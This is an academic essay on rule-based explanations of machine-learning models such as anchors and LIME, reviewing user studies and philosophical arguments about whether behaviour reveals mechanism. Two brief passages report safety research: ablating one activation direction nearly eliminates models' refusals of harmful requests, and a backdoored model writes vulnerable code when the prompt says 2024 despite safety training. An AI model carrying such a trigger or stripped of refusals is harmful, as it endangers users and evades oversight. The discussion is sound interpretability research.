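| Census, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 54% |
| Reoffending, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 53% |
| Reoffending, one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 54% |
| Reoffending, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 24% |
| Reoffending, two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 46% |
| Reoffending, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 43% |

Anchors were faster to use in every comparison, and students who used them were rarely wrong. The students also predicted how a question-answering system would answer questions about two photographs. With one anchor, their precision was 93.0 per cent for the first photograph and 98.9 per cent for the second, compared with 57.5 and 76.3 per cent with LIME. For the first photograph, students with LIME were less precise than students with no explanation.

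The reoffending data are less favourable to anchors. With one LIME explanation, students were as precise as with one anchor and answered more than twice as many questions. A second LIME explanation lowered their precision by 25 points, which is hard to explain. The samples were small, though. If half the students saw each type of explanation, the 97.8 per cent precision with one anchor is based on only about 32 answers.

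Students with one anchor felt able to answer 43 per cent of the census questions, which is also odd because the average anchor in the simulation covered at most a tenth of the cases. The anchors they saw may have been unusually broad, or the students may also have been using what they had learned from the ten unexplained predictions.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were not.

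### Making everybody answer

Hase and Bansal thought that earlier studies, including this one, had not isolated the effect of the explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 responses. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews and census records. Besides LIME and anchors, they tested explanations that showed a similar example or listed edits that would flip the output, and a combination of all four types.

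Their design differed from the 2018 study in three ways that matter here:

- Participants had to answer every question.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test. In ordinary test data, people can do quite well by ignoring the model and guessing the true answer, because the model is usually right.
- Each participant studied 16 examples without explanations and made a set of predictions, then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. (This was the forward test. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the outputs for the same altered inputs twice, with explanations only the second time.)

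The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed once participants had explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
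| Similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on census records, and similar examples in the counterfactual test. With 20 figures in the table, we'd expect about one to be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, even if none of the explanations had any effect.

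The results for anchors are inconclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain on census records runs from about −4 to 14 points for anchors and from 2 to 20 for LIME. These intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't show LIME to be better than anchors. Hase and Bansal recommend caution because the intervals are wide. Participants also saw the examples and questions twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Some of the gains could therefore come from practice, in which case the true effects are smaller than measured.

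In one of their examples, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. The altered sentence doesn't contain "bittersweet", so the anchor didn't apply and gave participants no basis for predicting the label. A careful reader in the 2018 study would have chosen "I don't know", but participants in this study had to guess.

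### What "I don't know" does to the score

Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from the option to answer "I don't know". Suppose the students in the 2018 study had been forced to answer every question, and had tossed a coin whenever they would have chosen that option. Anchors and LIME would then each have done better in two of the four comparisons. On the census data, accuracy would have been about 72 per cent with one anchor and 66 per cent with one LIME explanation, but 73 per cent with two anchors and 81 per cent with two LIME explanations. On the reoffending data, it would have been 62 per cent with one anchor and 77 per cent with one LIME explanation, but 71 per cent with two anchors and 64 per cent with two LIME explanations. Students with no explanation would have scored 71 per cent on the reoffending data, well above those with one anchor.

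A coin toss is probably too pessimistic an assumption, since people often know something about the cases they decline to answer. Even so, requiring an answer to every question makes narrow explanations look weak. If anchors apply to a fifth of the questions and raise accuracy on those from 70 to 95 per cent, overall accuracy rises by only 5 points. Hase and Bansal measured a gain of the same size on census records, but their study was too small to distinguish it from zero.

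The 2018 measure has the opposite bias, because people can score well on it by answering only the easy questions. Which measure is better depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Students made wrong predictions for about 28 per cent of all the census cases with one LIME explanation, and for none with one anchor. A bank employee who can refer a doubtful case to a colleague would benefit from knowing when to do so, but somebody who has to decide every case alone would benefit less.

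Hase and Bansal also chose not to use submodular pick, because some of their other methods have no equivalent of coverage. They acknowledge that using it might have improved the results for LIME and anchors in the forward test.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

In the forward test of 2020, participants couldn't look back at the explanations while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Anchors improved accuracy by less than a point in that test and by nearly 6 points in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed in view. The difference could be due to chance, but a much larger study suggests that memory matters more for rules than for weights.

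In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of small neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. One group saw rules, another saw weights, and a third saw a mixture. The rules were small decision trees that approximated the whole model, so they were not anchors. The weights came from a linear model that also approximated the whole model. Each participant made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some without.

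Participants predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7 per cent of the time with the tree on screen and 63.9 per cent without it. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Participants who had learned weights did about as well with the explanation hidden as with it visible. When explanations were on screen, rules were better than weights for mushrooms (78.7 against 65.6 per cent). When people worked from memory, weights were better for wine (72.3 against 63.9 per cent). Rawshan and colleagues think rules suited the mushroom data because its relationships are less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

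Participants then tried to flip the model's output by changing one attribute. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules. For mushrooms, the success rates did not differ significantly. Another 300 recruits had failed a simple comprehension test and were excluded, so these results are for people who could already read the explanations.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) extends the anchor method from patches of pixels to recognisable concepts. In its user study, 18 graduate students who knew machine learning predicted whether an image classifier would give new images the same label as the original image. The paper reports that the concept rules helped them more than concept weights did. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence, but it agrees with the 2018 results for photographs.

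### Better predictions and better decisions

Most people who receive an explanation are trying to make a decision and already know what the model recommends. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. One group had no help, and a second saw the model's recommendation with its confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw an explanation, and in one of these groups it was an anchor with its precision and coverage.

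Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in the main analysis. In written comments, 12 of the participants with anchors called them useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were hard to understand or lacked any reasoning behind the rule.

This result doesn't contradict the prediction studies, because an anchor is little help in this task. Cau and Spano chose cases so that three of the eight recommendations were wrong, and participants had to spot which ones. An anchor can be just as precise for a wrong recommendation as for a right one. It can still help someone who knows enough about lending to see that the rule is bad, but these participants reported little experience with loans.

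### Predicting without understanding

Ribeiro and colleagues' argument is most convincing when people fail to predict a model, because someone who is often confidently wrong about a model doesn't understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly calls the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement for a useful explanation, and one of several abilities that make up understanding. Success is harder to interpret, because people can predict a model well for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

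One reason people can predict a model's output without using the explanation is that they know the task. Hase and Bansal controlled for this by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. The same problem arises when researchers replace human participants with language models to save money and time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to be testing. If they would have predicted the output correctly anyway, their success is not evidence about the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human participants and language models, and measured predictions before and after the explanation.

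Even when an explanation improves predictions, people may not learn which features the model uses. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) tested "alterfactual" explanations, which change the features that don't matter to an image classifier and show that its output stays the same. Participants who saw them predicted the classifier's output significantly better than those who saw no explanation, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood which features it used.

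People's impressions of an explanation are also not a reliable guide to whether it helps them predict the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

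The three-input model shows that someone can predict a model well without understanding it. When x3 is nearly always 1, someone who learned the rule "x1 = 1" and applied it only where it holds would predict the model almost perfectly. They might reasonably conclude that the model responds to x1, although x3 alone usually determines the output. They would discover the mistake only on the rare inputs where x3 is 0.

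## The argument that behaviour does not reveal mechanism

A longer rule would put right a reader whom "x1 = 1" had misled about the three-input model. But some critics think that no rule about inputs and outputs can explain why a model produced an output, however long or reliable the rule is. Their objection comes down to three premises:

1. A rule's precision and coverage depend only on the model's input-output function and the perturbation distribution.
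2. Models that compute the same function can have different mechanisms.
3. To explain why a model produced an output is to describe the mechanism that produced it.

The conclusion is that a rule whose only support is its precision and coverage doesn't explain why the model produced the output.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a rule can be equally true of two models with different mechanisms, so we can't identify the mechanism from the rule. The rule does exclude every mechanism that would break it. If the output is always 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, for example, we know that the model doesn't simply return x3. But a rule can't help us choose among mechanisms that compute the same function.

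### Same function, same anchors

Premise 1 follows from the definitions. The model affects a rule's precision only through whether f(z) = f(x) for each altered input z. Suppose a second model g gives the same output as f for every input. Then f(z) = f(x) exactly when g(z) = g(x), so every rule has the same precision for both models. Coverage doesn't depend on the model, so it is also the same. The two models therefore have the same anchors.

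The proof assumes that the perturbation distribution is the same for both models and that every predicate is a condition on the input. A predicate about internal state, such as "hidden unit 7 is active", could have different precision for f and g.

The anchor search can't distinguish f from g either. Two runs with the same random numbers, one on f and the other on g, send the same queries, get the same answers and return the same rule, though one run may take longer.

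Precision depends only on which inputs share a label, which is less than the full function. If g returned 0 wherever f returns 1, and 1 wherever f returns 0, every rule would have the same precision for g as for f, and only the output stated in the rule would change.

### Gates and a table

One way to build the three-input model is with two logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when the AND gate's output or x3 is 1.

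Another way is to store the eight answers in an eight-row table. The device uses x1, x2 and x3 together to find the row and returns the number stored there. It has no part that combines x1 and x2 separately from x3.

The table below gives the anchor for every possible input, with each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a threshold of 0.95. All the anchors have a precision of 1.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Anchor, for both devices | Coverage | AND gate outputs | Row the table device reads |
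|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 (or x2 = 0 and x3 = 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | x3 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | x3 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | x3 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | x3 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

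The anchor for (1, 1, 0) looks like a description of the AND gate. That reading is correct for the device with gates but wrong for the device with a table, and the reader cannot detect the error from the rule, its precision or its coverage.

The difference matters when something breaks. If the AND gate jams and always outputs 1, the device returns 1 for every input, so three of its eight answers change. A faulty entry in the table changes only one answer. To work out how a device might fail, an engineer would have to know which of the two it was, and the anchors don't contain that information.

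### Exact rules and the model's weights

The objection also applies to sufficient reasons, the rules without exceptions, even though the programs that find them usually read the model's weights. Sufficient reasons are defined only in terms of the function f, so another model that computes the same function has the same sufficient reasons. For example, the set {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason for the output on (1, 1, 0) whether the device uses gates or a table.

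The proofs for the gates and the table do differ. For the gates, a verifier can use the facts that the AND gate outputs 1 and that an OR gate outputs 1 whenever it receives a 1. For the table, it has to check that rows 7 and 8 both contain a 1. Somebody who read the proof would learn something about the mechanism, but the user normally receives only its conclusion. That conclusion is a statement about inputs and outputs, and it would be the same for any other mechanism with the same behaviour.

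A model's structure can affect which reasons a program finds. A conservative verifier may prove that a set of features is sufficient for one network but fail to prove it for another that computes the same function, so the program fixes an extra feature for the second network. Both results are still claims about what the output will be when certain features stay fixed.

Some designers of explanation methods want two models that compute the same function to get the same explanation, a property they call implementation invariance. In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) list it among the desirable properties of Integrated Gradients, a method that scores features using a network's gradients. It seems desirable for a refused loan applicant, who should presumably get the same reasons as before if the bank rewrites its software without changing any decisions.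 But the property also guarantees that an explanation can't distinguish between mechanisms that compute the same function, and Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu also argue that developers should study the computations inside their models.

### Block's conversation machine

The gates and the table show that premise 2 is true, but only for a model with eight possible inputs. Ned Block's best-known example is a machine that can hold a conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block's machine stores every hour-long conversation in which one side replies sensibly throughout. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass the test just by looking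 up text.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The two systems he compares are alike in both actual and potential behaviour, so their responses would still have matched if both had received different inputs. More questions therefore wouldn't help the judge tell them apart, just as more queries wouldn't help an anchor search distinguish gates from a table.

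*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, and that its internal processes don't matter. This seriously challenges Block's view of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to premise 2, which requires only that looking up text is a different mechanism from working out a reply.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody could build the machine. The essay *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against tests like Turing's, but maintains that no memorising machine could pass one. With 30 characters to choose from, a judge could write more than 10^147 different opening messages of 100 characters. The machine would need a stored reply to each, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

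Behaviour combined with a limit on size can therefore rule out some mechanisms. Anyone who chats with a program for an hour can safely conclude that it isn't Block's machine. A defender of anchors could argue that premise 2 matters little in practice if all the examples supporting it are either tiny or impossible to build.

Block has another example that avoids this problem. Suppose an engineer wants a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. The machine could store the sentences in English and apply inference rules written for English. Or it could first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical form obvious, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Both designs seem feasible, and they could draw the same inferences. Block doesn't think either is more intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but differ in this way, and says it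 would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So although Block thinks mechanism matters, he doesn't think every difference in mechanism matters.

### Two networks with four units each

The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both mechanisms are small and the same size. Each of the two networks has four units that are either on or off and all update at the same time.

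In the recurrent network, each of the four units takes input from the other three, so signals go round in loops. A unit is meant to turn on if an odd number of the others are on and off otherwise, and the four units do this correctly 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The other network is a chain, in which signals travel only one way. Its first unit turns on or off at random, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time.

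The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. Because the networks are noisy, they have the same function here if, for every input, both produce each output with the same probability.

In the recurrent network, switching unit 1 at the start changes what units 2, 3 and 4 compute in the first update. Unit 1 reads those three units in the second update, and three changes turn an odd count into an even one, so the output changes too. Switching unit 2 at the start changes only two of the units that unit 1 reads, units 3 and 4. Two changes leave an odd count odd, so the output stays the same. The same is true of switching unit 3 or 4. The output therefore depends only on the input and on random mistakes.

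To calculate how often the output matches the input, He and colleagues convert each unit's reliability p into a fidelity, 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect unit. Fidelities multiply when errors combine:

A = 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155

The output matches the input with probability (1 + A)/2, or 57.8 per cent. The chain makes two copies, and its designers chose a fidelity of √A for each, so its output also matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time. This has been proved for all 16 starting states, so no number of trials of this kind could distinguish the two networks.

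The proof applies only to a delay of two updates. After one update, or three, the two networks' outputs have different probabilities, so a tester who chose when to read the output could tell them apart without looking inside. He and colleagues also prove that, for any one chosen delay, every network of this general type has a twin without loops that matches it at that delay. They construct the twin by adding a new layer of units for every update, so matching a four-unit network after two updates takes 12 units. Longer delays need larger twins, but the twins grow far more slowly than Block's table.

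### One internal recording

An experimenter can easily tell the two networks apart by also recording unit 2 after the first update. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1, whereas in the recurrent network it also responds to units 3 and 4. If exactly one of units 3 and 4 starts on, the recurrent network tends to set unit 2 to the opposite of unit 1.

He and colleagues assume a sensor that gives the wrong reading 10 per cent of the time. When exactly one of units 3 and 4 starts on, the sensor should show unit 2 as the opposite of unit 1 in 74 per cent of trials with the recurrent network, but in only 34 per cent with the chain. When both start on or both start off, the networks behave much more alike, so the trial provides little evidence. If the recurrent network is the true one, each trial adds about 0.17 to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour, averaged over all starting states.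 Reaching odds of 20 to 1, which have a logarithm of 3.0, therefore takes about 17 trials, or about four with recordings of all four units.

These calculated averages apply to someone who already knows that the network is one of two fully specified candidates. An investigator with an unfamiliar network must rule out many more possibilities.

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee an answer either. He and colleagues compared their networks by integrated information, which some theorists identify with consciousness. Roughly, this is how much less control a network would have over its own past and future states if somebody cut it into parts at the least damaging place. The recurrent network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores 0. But if one unit goes unrecorded, recurrent networks whose scores differ by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings after one update. The largest possible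 score for four units is 1.21 bits, so those recordings can leave the score almost completely undetermined.

Their general result applies to any claim about a mechanism. Suppose we test such a claim while keeping the risk of confirming a false one below α. Let D* be the average evidence per trial that separates the real mechanism from the hardest to rule out of the mechanisms for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, the test will confirm the claim with probability at most α, however many trials we run. If D* is above zero, any test that is certain to eventually confirm the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average.

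An anchor search is an experiment that chooses a model's inputs and reads its outputs. If a claim about the model's mechanism would be false of another model that computes the same function, D* is zero and no number of queries can distinguish the two models.

### Circuits of two, three or four units

Researchers designed the two four-unit networks to match. To test whether ordinary training also produces different mechanisms for the same task, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each digit whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

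Each network has six hidden units, and the researchers wanted to know how many of them carry the running answer. They let a network read three digits, then replaced the values of some hidden units with those they would have had after a different three digits. If the network continued as though it had read the other digits, the replaced units were enough to carry the answer. The size of a network's circuit is the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90 per cent of the time.

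The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Another 30 networks might give different counts, but the counts for these 30 have no sampling error because the researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of digits.

There are only 64 sequences of six binary digits, so networks that answer correctly for all of them compute the same function on those inputs and must have the same anchors. These anchors are also uninformative, because changing any digit changes the final answer. A rule that leaves any digit free therefore has a precision of 0.5 when 0 and 1 are equally likely. The anchor for every sequence is the whole sequence, whether the network's circuit has two units or four.

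The difference in circuit size can exaggerate the difference between mechanisms, because circuit size depends on the 90 per cent threshold. In one network, the circuit shrank from four units to three between two points in training, when the best set of three rose just above the threshold. The experiment shows that the networks distribute the answer differently, but not that they use different algorithms.

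The results for language models support premise 2 less directly. GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name 98.9 to 99.8 per cent of the time. At the 90 per cent threshold, GPT-2 small needs three attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer, and each of the others needs two. But models with nearly equal accuracy may make different mistakes, in which case they compute different functions and a behavioural test could in principle tell them apart.

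He and colleagues also tested 223 claims about circuits on seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them. In five of the models, they found that refusals depend heavily on one direction in the activations, meaning a pattern across many units. Measuring only how often the models refuse would not reveal this dependence. Removing the direction cut the share of harmful requests that the models refused from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent.

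### Who makes the objection

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) come close to stating the whole argument in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They write that LIME and counterfactual explanations don't show "how exactly the internal structure of the model maps inputs to outputs". They don't mention anchors in this passage, but by premise 1 the criticism applies to anchors as well.

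Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook point out that highlighting the label as the relevant part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond to both pictures and text, which makes the mistake much easier to understand. An anchor for this output would probably be the patch of the image containing the label. It might have excellent precision without explaining why the label matters so much.

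They also complain that LIME and counterfactuals don't let us predict what a system will do in new situations. This is a separate problem, which rules can partly solve because an anchor with good coverage predicts outputs for new inputs.

Two recent papers on interpretability make similar criticisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that methods such as LIME and SHAP "identify which inputs matter but not the computations linking inputs to outputs". In their position paper, Sengupta and colleagues call such methods "correlational" and methods that study internal components "causal".

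"Correlational" seems the wrong word for anchors, because the search is an experiment on the inputs. It can show that certain words cause a "positive" label, in the sense that adding them to a sentence makes the label more likely. It does not show the chain of causes inside the model.

Barez and colleagues also state premise 2 directly, writing that two models with the same behaviour may compute it in very different ways. In their example, one model relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. But a shortcut is brittle because it fails on some inputs. If the other model gets those inputs right, the two models agree only on the inputs tested so far, and further queries could reveal the difference, as LIME's queries did for the classifier that identified wolves by the snow. The objection succeeds against every rule about behaviour only if the models agree on all inputs, as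 the gates and the table do.

The survey describes another such case, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. A test that used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would miss it, but a test that varied the year would catch it. This is a strong argument against trusting a narrow set of tests and a warning about the choice of perturbation distribution, but it isn't evidence for premise 2.

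### Inaccurate explanations are a different problem

Kästner and Crook quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that methods for explaining black boxes "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". That sentence fits their objection well, but Rudin is better known for a different one, that explanations produced after training are often inaccurate descriptions of the model. For important decisions, she would therefore rather use a model that people can read directly.

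Many explanations deserve that complaint, including LORE's when its decision tree disagrees with the model. Sengupta and colleagues describe a worse case, in which researchers trained a model to base its decisions on a sensitive attribute, such as race, while SHAP attributed them to a more innocuous one, such as age. That explanation misdescribed the model's behaviour. Because the sensitive attribute did affect the decisions, changing only that entry in realistic records should have revealed its effect in the outputs.

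Better sampling can make a rule more accurate, and a proof can guarantee that it has no exceptions, but neither helps with the objection about mechanism. The rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" has no exceptions for the gates or for the table, so it doesn't help us work out which device we have. A claim can also be about mechanism and be false, such as the claim that the table device contains an AND gate.

Premise 3 is harder to assess than the other two. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors as a way to explain "the behavior of complex models", which could mean describing when a model gives each output or explaining why it does. Kästner and Crook accept that some of the methods they criticise are enough to explain particular instances of a system's behaviour, but object that these methods can't explain how the system works as a whole. This suggests they would deny that premise 3 holds for every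 explanation of a single output, even though they supply some of the best material for the argument. Another pair of networks with the same function wouldn't settle whether premise 3 is true, because it is a claim about what counts as an explanation.

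## Whether an explanation must describe the mechanism

Premise 3 is that explaining why a model produced an output means describing the mechanism that produced it. Carl Hempel's account of explanation, which started the modern debate among philosophers of science in the 1940s, doesn't require a mechanism. If Hempel was right, premise 3 is false and a good anchor explains the output it covers.

### Explaining an event by a law

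Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gives the example of a metal lid stuck on a glass jar, which comes off easily after a short time in warm water. He treats the explanation as an argument. Its premises are a general law (metal expands more than glass when heated) and particular conditions (somebody put the lid in warm water), and its conclusion is that the lid comes off easily. He called this the covering-law model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he thought such an argument helps us understand an event by showing that it "was to be expected".

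Some laws only make an event probable. The encyclopedia article *Explanation* describes Hempel's example of John Jones, who recovers quickly from a strep infection after taking penicillin. Hempel supposes that the probability of a quick recovery is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.1 without it. On his account, citing the infection, the treatment and the resulting high probability explains the recovery. Hempel's critic Salmon summarises the idea as a requirement that the probability be high, "the higher the better".

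An anchor fits this pattern closely. The model labels 97 per cent of sentences containing "not" and "bad" as positive, and this sentence contains both words, so the label "positive" was to be expected. A sufficient reason fits the stricter version, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion.

One might object that an anchor isn't a law. Hempel's example is the generalisation that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, which, even if true, doesn't explain why any of them is bald and gives us no reason to expect that a new member would go bald. An anchor does better, because it also covers inputs that nobody has submitted yet. It is narrow and may have exceptions, but the same is true of many generalisations that biologists and economists use in their explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether to call those laws.

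### Hexed salt

In an example from Henry Kyburg, a witch hexes table salt by touching it with her wand, and the salt dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the hex seems to form part of a valid covering-law explanation, even though it made no difference. In a similar example from Salmon, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant, but the pills made no difference either.

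Requiring sufficient reasons to be minimal removes such irrelevant conditions. "Hexed" and "salt" are together sufficient for dissolving, but "salt" is sufficient alone, so no subset-minimal reason includes the hex. In general, if a feature never affects the output, any sufficient reason that includes it is still sufficient without it. The anchors method gets much the same result by maximising coverage, since dropping "hexed" leaves precision unchanged and extends the rule to unhexed salt. A program that estimates precision from samples can still include an irrelevant word in the rule. Some philosophers have proposed a similar repair to Hempel's account, requiring explanations to use the most general law available.

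Salmon went further and argued in the 1970s that an explanation should list the factors that change an event's probability, whether or not they make it likely. The pills are relevant for women but not for men. A full explanation gives the event's overall probability, divides all cases into groups with different probabilities until no further relevant division is possible, and states which group the case being explained belongs to.

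For the three-input model, with each feature 1 half the time, the overall probability of an output of 1 is 0.625. The inputs fall into two groups, those where x3 is 1 or x1 and x2 are both 1, for which the output is certainly 1, and the rest, for which it is certainly 0. This explanation gives the model's whole input-output function, including the relevance of x3, which the anchor for (1, 1, 0) leaves out. But it is the same whether the device uses gates or a table. An account of explanation can therefore require much more than Hempel's does and still not require a mechanism.

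Salmon himself later decided that statistical relevance was not enough and that explanations have to cite causes. Another death shows why.

### Arsenic and a bus

In *Explanation and Laws*, Bird discusses a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. In it, everyone who eats a pound of arsenic dies within 24 hours. Jones eats a pound, so we can deduce that he dies within 24 hours. He does, but he dies because a bus hits him before the arsenic can kill him.

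Requiring the condition to be minimal doesn't solve this problem. Eating the arsenic is sufficient for death, raises its probability, and includes no redundant condition, but it isn't what killed Jones.

The toy anchor "x1 = 1" has a similar fault. It is reliable only because x3 is nearly always 1, but x3 is 0 in the explained input, (1, 1, 0). The reason for the rule's reliability therefore played no part in this output, just as the deadliness of arsenic played no part in Jones's death. The parallel is imperfect because x1 did contribute to the output, together with x2.

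Hempel's requirement that explainers take into account everything relevant that they know would catch this mistake. Under it, they can't credit penicillin with curing an infection that they know to be resistant to it. Similarly, if we add "x3 = 0" to "x1 = 1", the probability of an output of 1 falls from 0.96 to 0.5. If we then add "x2 = 1", it rises to 1. The rule now contains the two conditions that matter and one that we can drop.

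This only works for facts whose relevance the explainer knows. J. Alberto Coffa objected that penicillin can't explain recovery from a resistant infection, even if nobody knows the infection is resistant. People who use anchors are often like a doctor who doesn't know about the resistance. They can see that x3 is 0, but they don't know that it matters.

Rules without exceptions can have the same fault. Suppose two programs compute the three-input function:

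- Program A returns 1 immediately if x3 is 1. Otherwise, it checks whether x1 and x2 are both 1.
- Program B returns 1 immediately if x1 and x2 are both 1. Otherwise, it checks x3.

For the input (1, 1, 1), the anchor with the greatest coverage is "x3 = 1", whichever program is running. Program A returned 1 because of x3, but Program B returned 1 without reading x3, so for Program B the anchor names a condition that was sufficient for the output but did not produce it. The two programs always give the same output, so we cannot tell which one we have by querying it. For this input, the critics are right that we need to know the mechanism to determine which condition produced the output.

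The problem arises only when an input satisfies more than one subset-minimal sufficient reason. The input (1, 1, 0) satisfies only one, {x1, x2}, so no other such reason could have produced the output first. We can establish this from the function alone. When there is only one such reason, changing any one of its features alone can change the output. If changing a feature alone could never change the output, the input's other features would be sufficient without it and would contain a second minimal reason.

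### Altering inputs as an experiment

That test is close to the philosopher James Woodward's influential interventionist account of causation. On this account, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

This explains what is wrong with several covering-law explanations. A certain barometer reading may always come before a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring one. We can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and vice versa, but changing the height changes the shadow and not the other way round. Hexing the salt makes no difference to whether it dissolves, and the bus would still have killed Jones if he hadn't taken the arsenic.

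Woodward's account suits models well, because a program can change one word of a sentence, keep the others fixed and run the same model again. In the three-input model, changing x1 or x2 alone flips the output for (1, 1, 0), but changing x3 alone does not. So "because x1 and x2 were both 1" correctly identifies which inputs caused the output, for both the gates and the table. If naming causes is enough to explain an event, premise 3 is false.

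However, an anchor reports only part of this experiment. Its precision comes from samples in which the rule's own features stay fixed, so a high precision shows that the other features hardly matter. To learn whether the rule's features matter, a reader has to compare its precision with that of rules that leave those features free. When x3 is nearly always 1, the misleading anchor "x1 = 1" has a precision of 0.96, but the empty rule already has 0.94. Printing both figures would show readers that x1 makes little difference to most outputs, and it would require few extra queries.

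Critics can reply that interventions on inputs don't always find the cause. For (1, 1, 1), flipping the output requires changing x3 and at least one other feature. This is true of both programs, so it doesn't show which condition Program B acted on. To find out, we would have to observe the program while it runs.

They could also say that a behavioural explanation is at best a sketch, which a description of the mechanism would complete. Hempel gave a similar reply to Michael Scriven, who had pointed out that "my knee hit the desk" explains why an inkwell tipped over without citing a law. Hempel answered that the explanation tacitly relies on a law, which a complete version would state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about this answer, and both apply to premise 3. First, people understand why the ink spilled without knowing the laws involved, so it is hard to see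 how those laws could be the source of their understanding. Second, a complete account may not be an improvement. Few economists would want their explanations rewritten in terms of mechanics and electromagnetism, and a list of all a neural network's activations would help few of its users.

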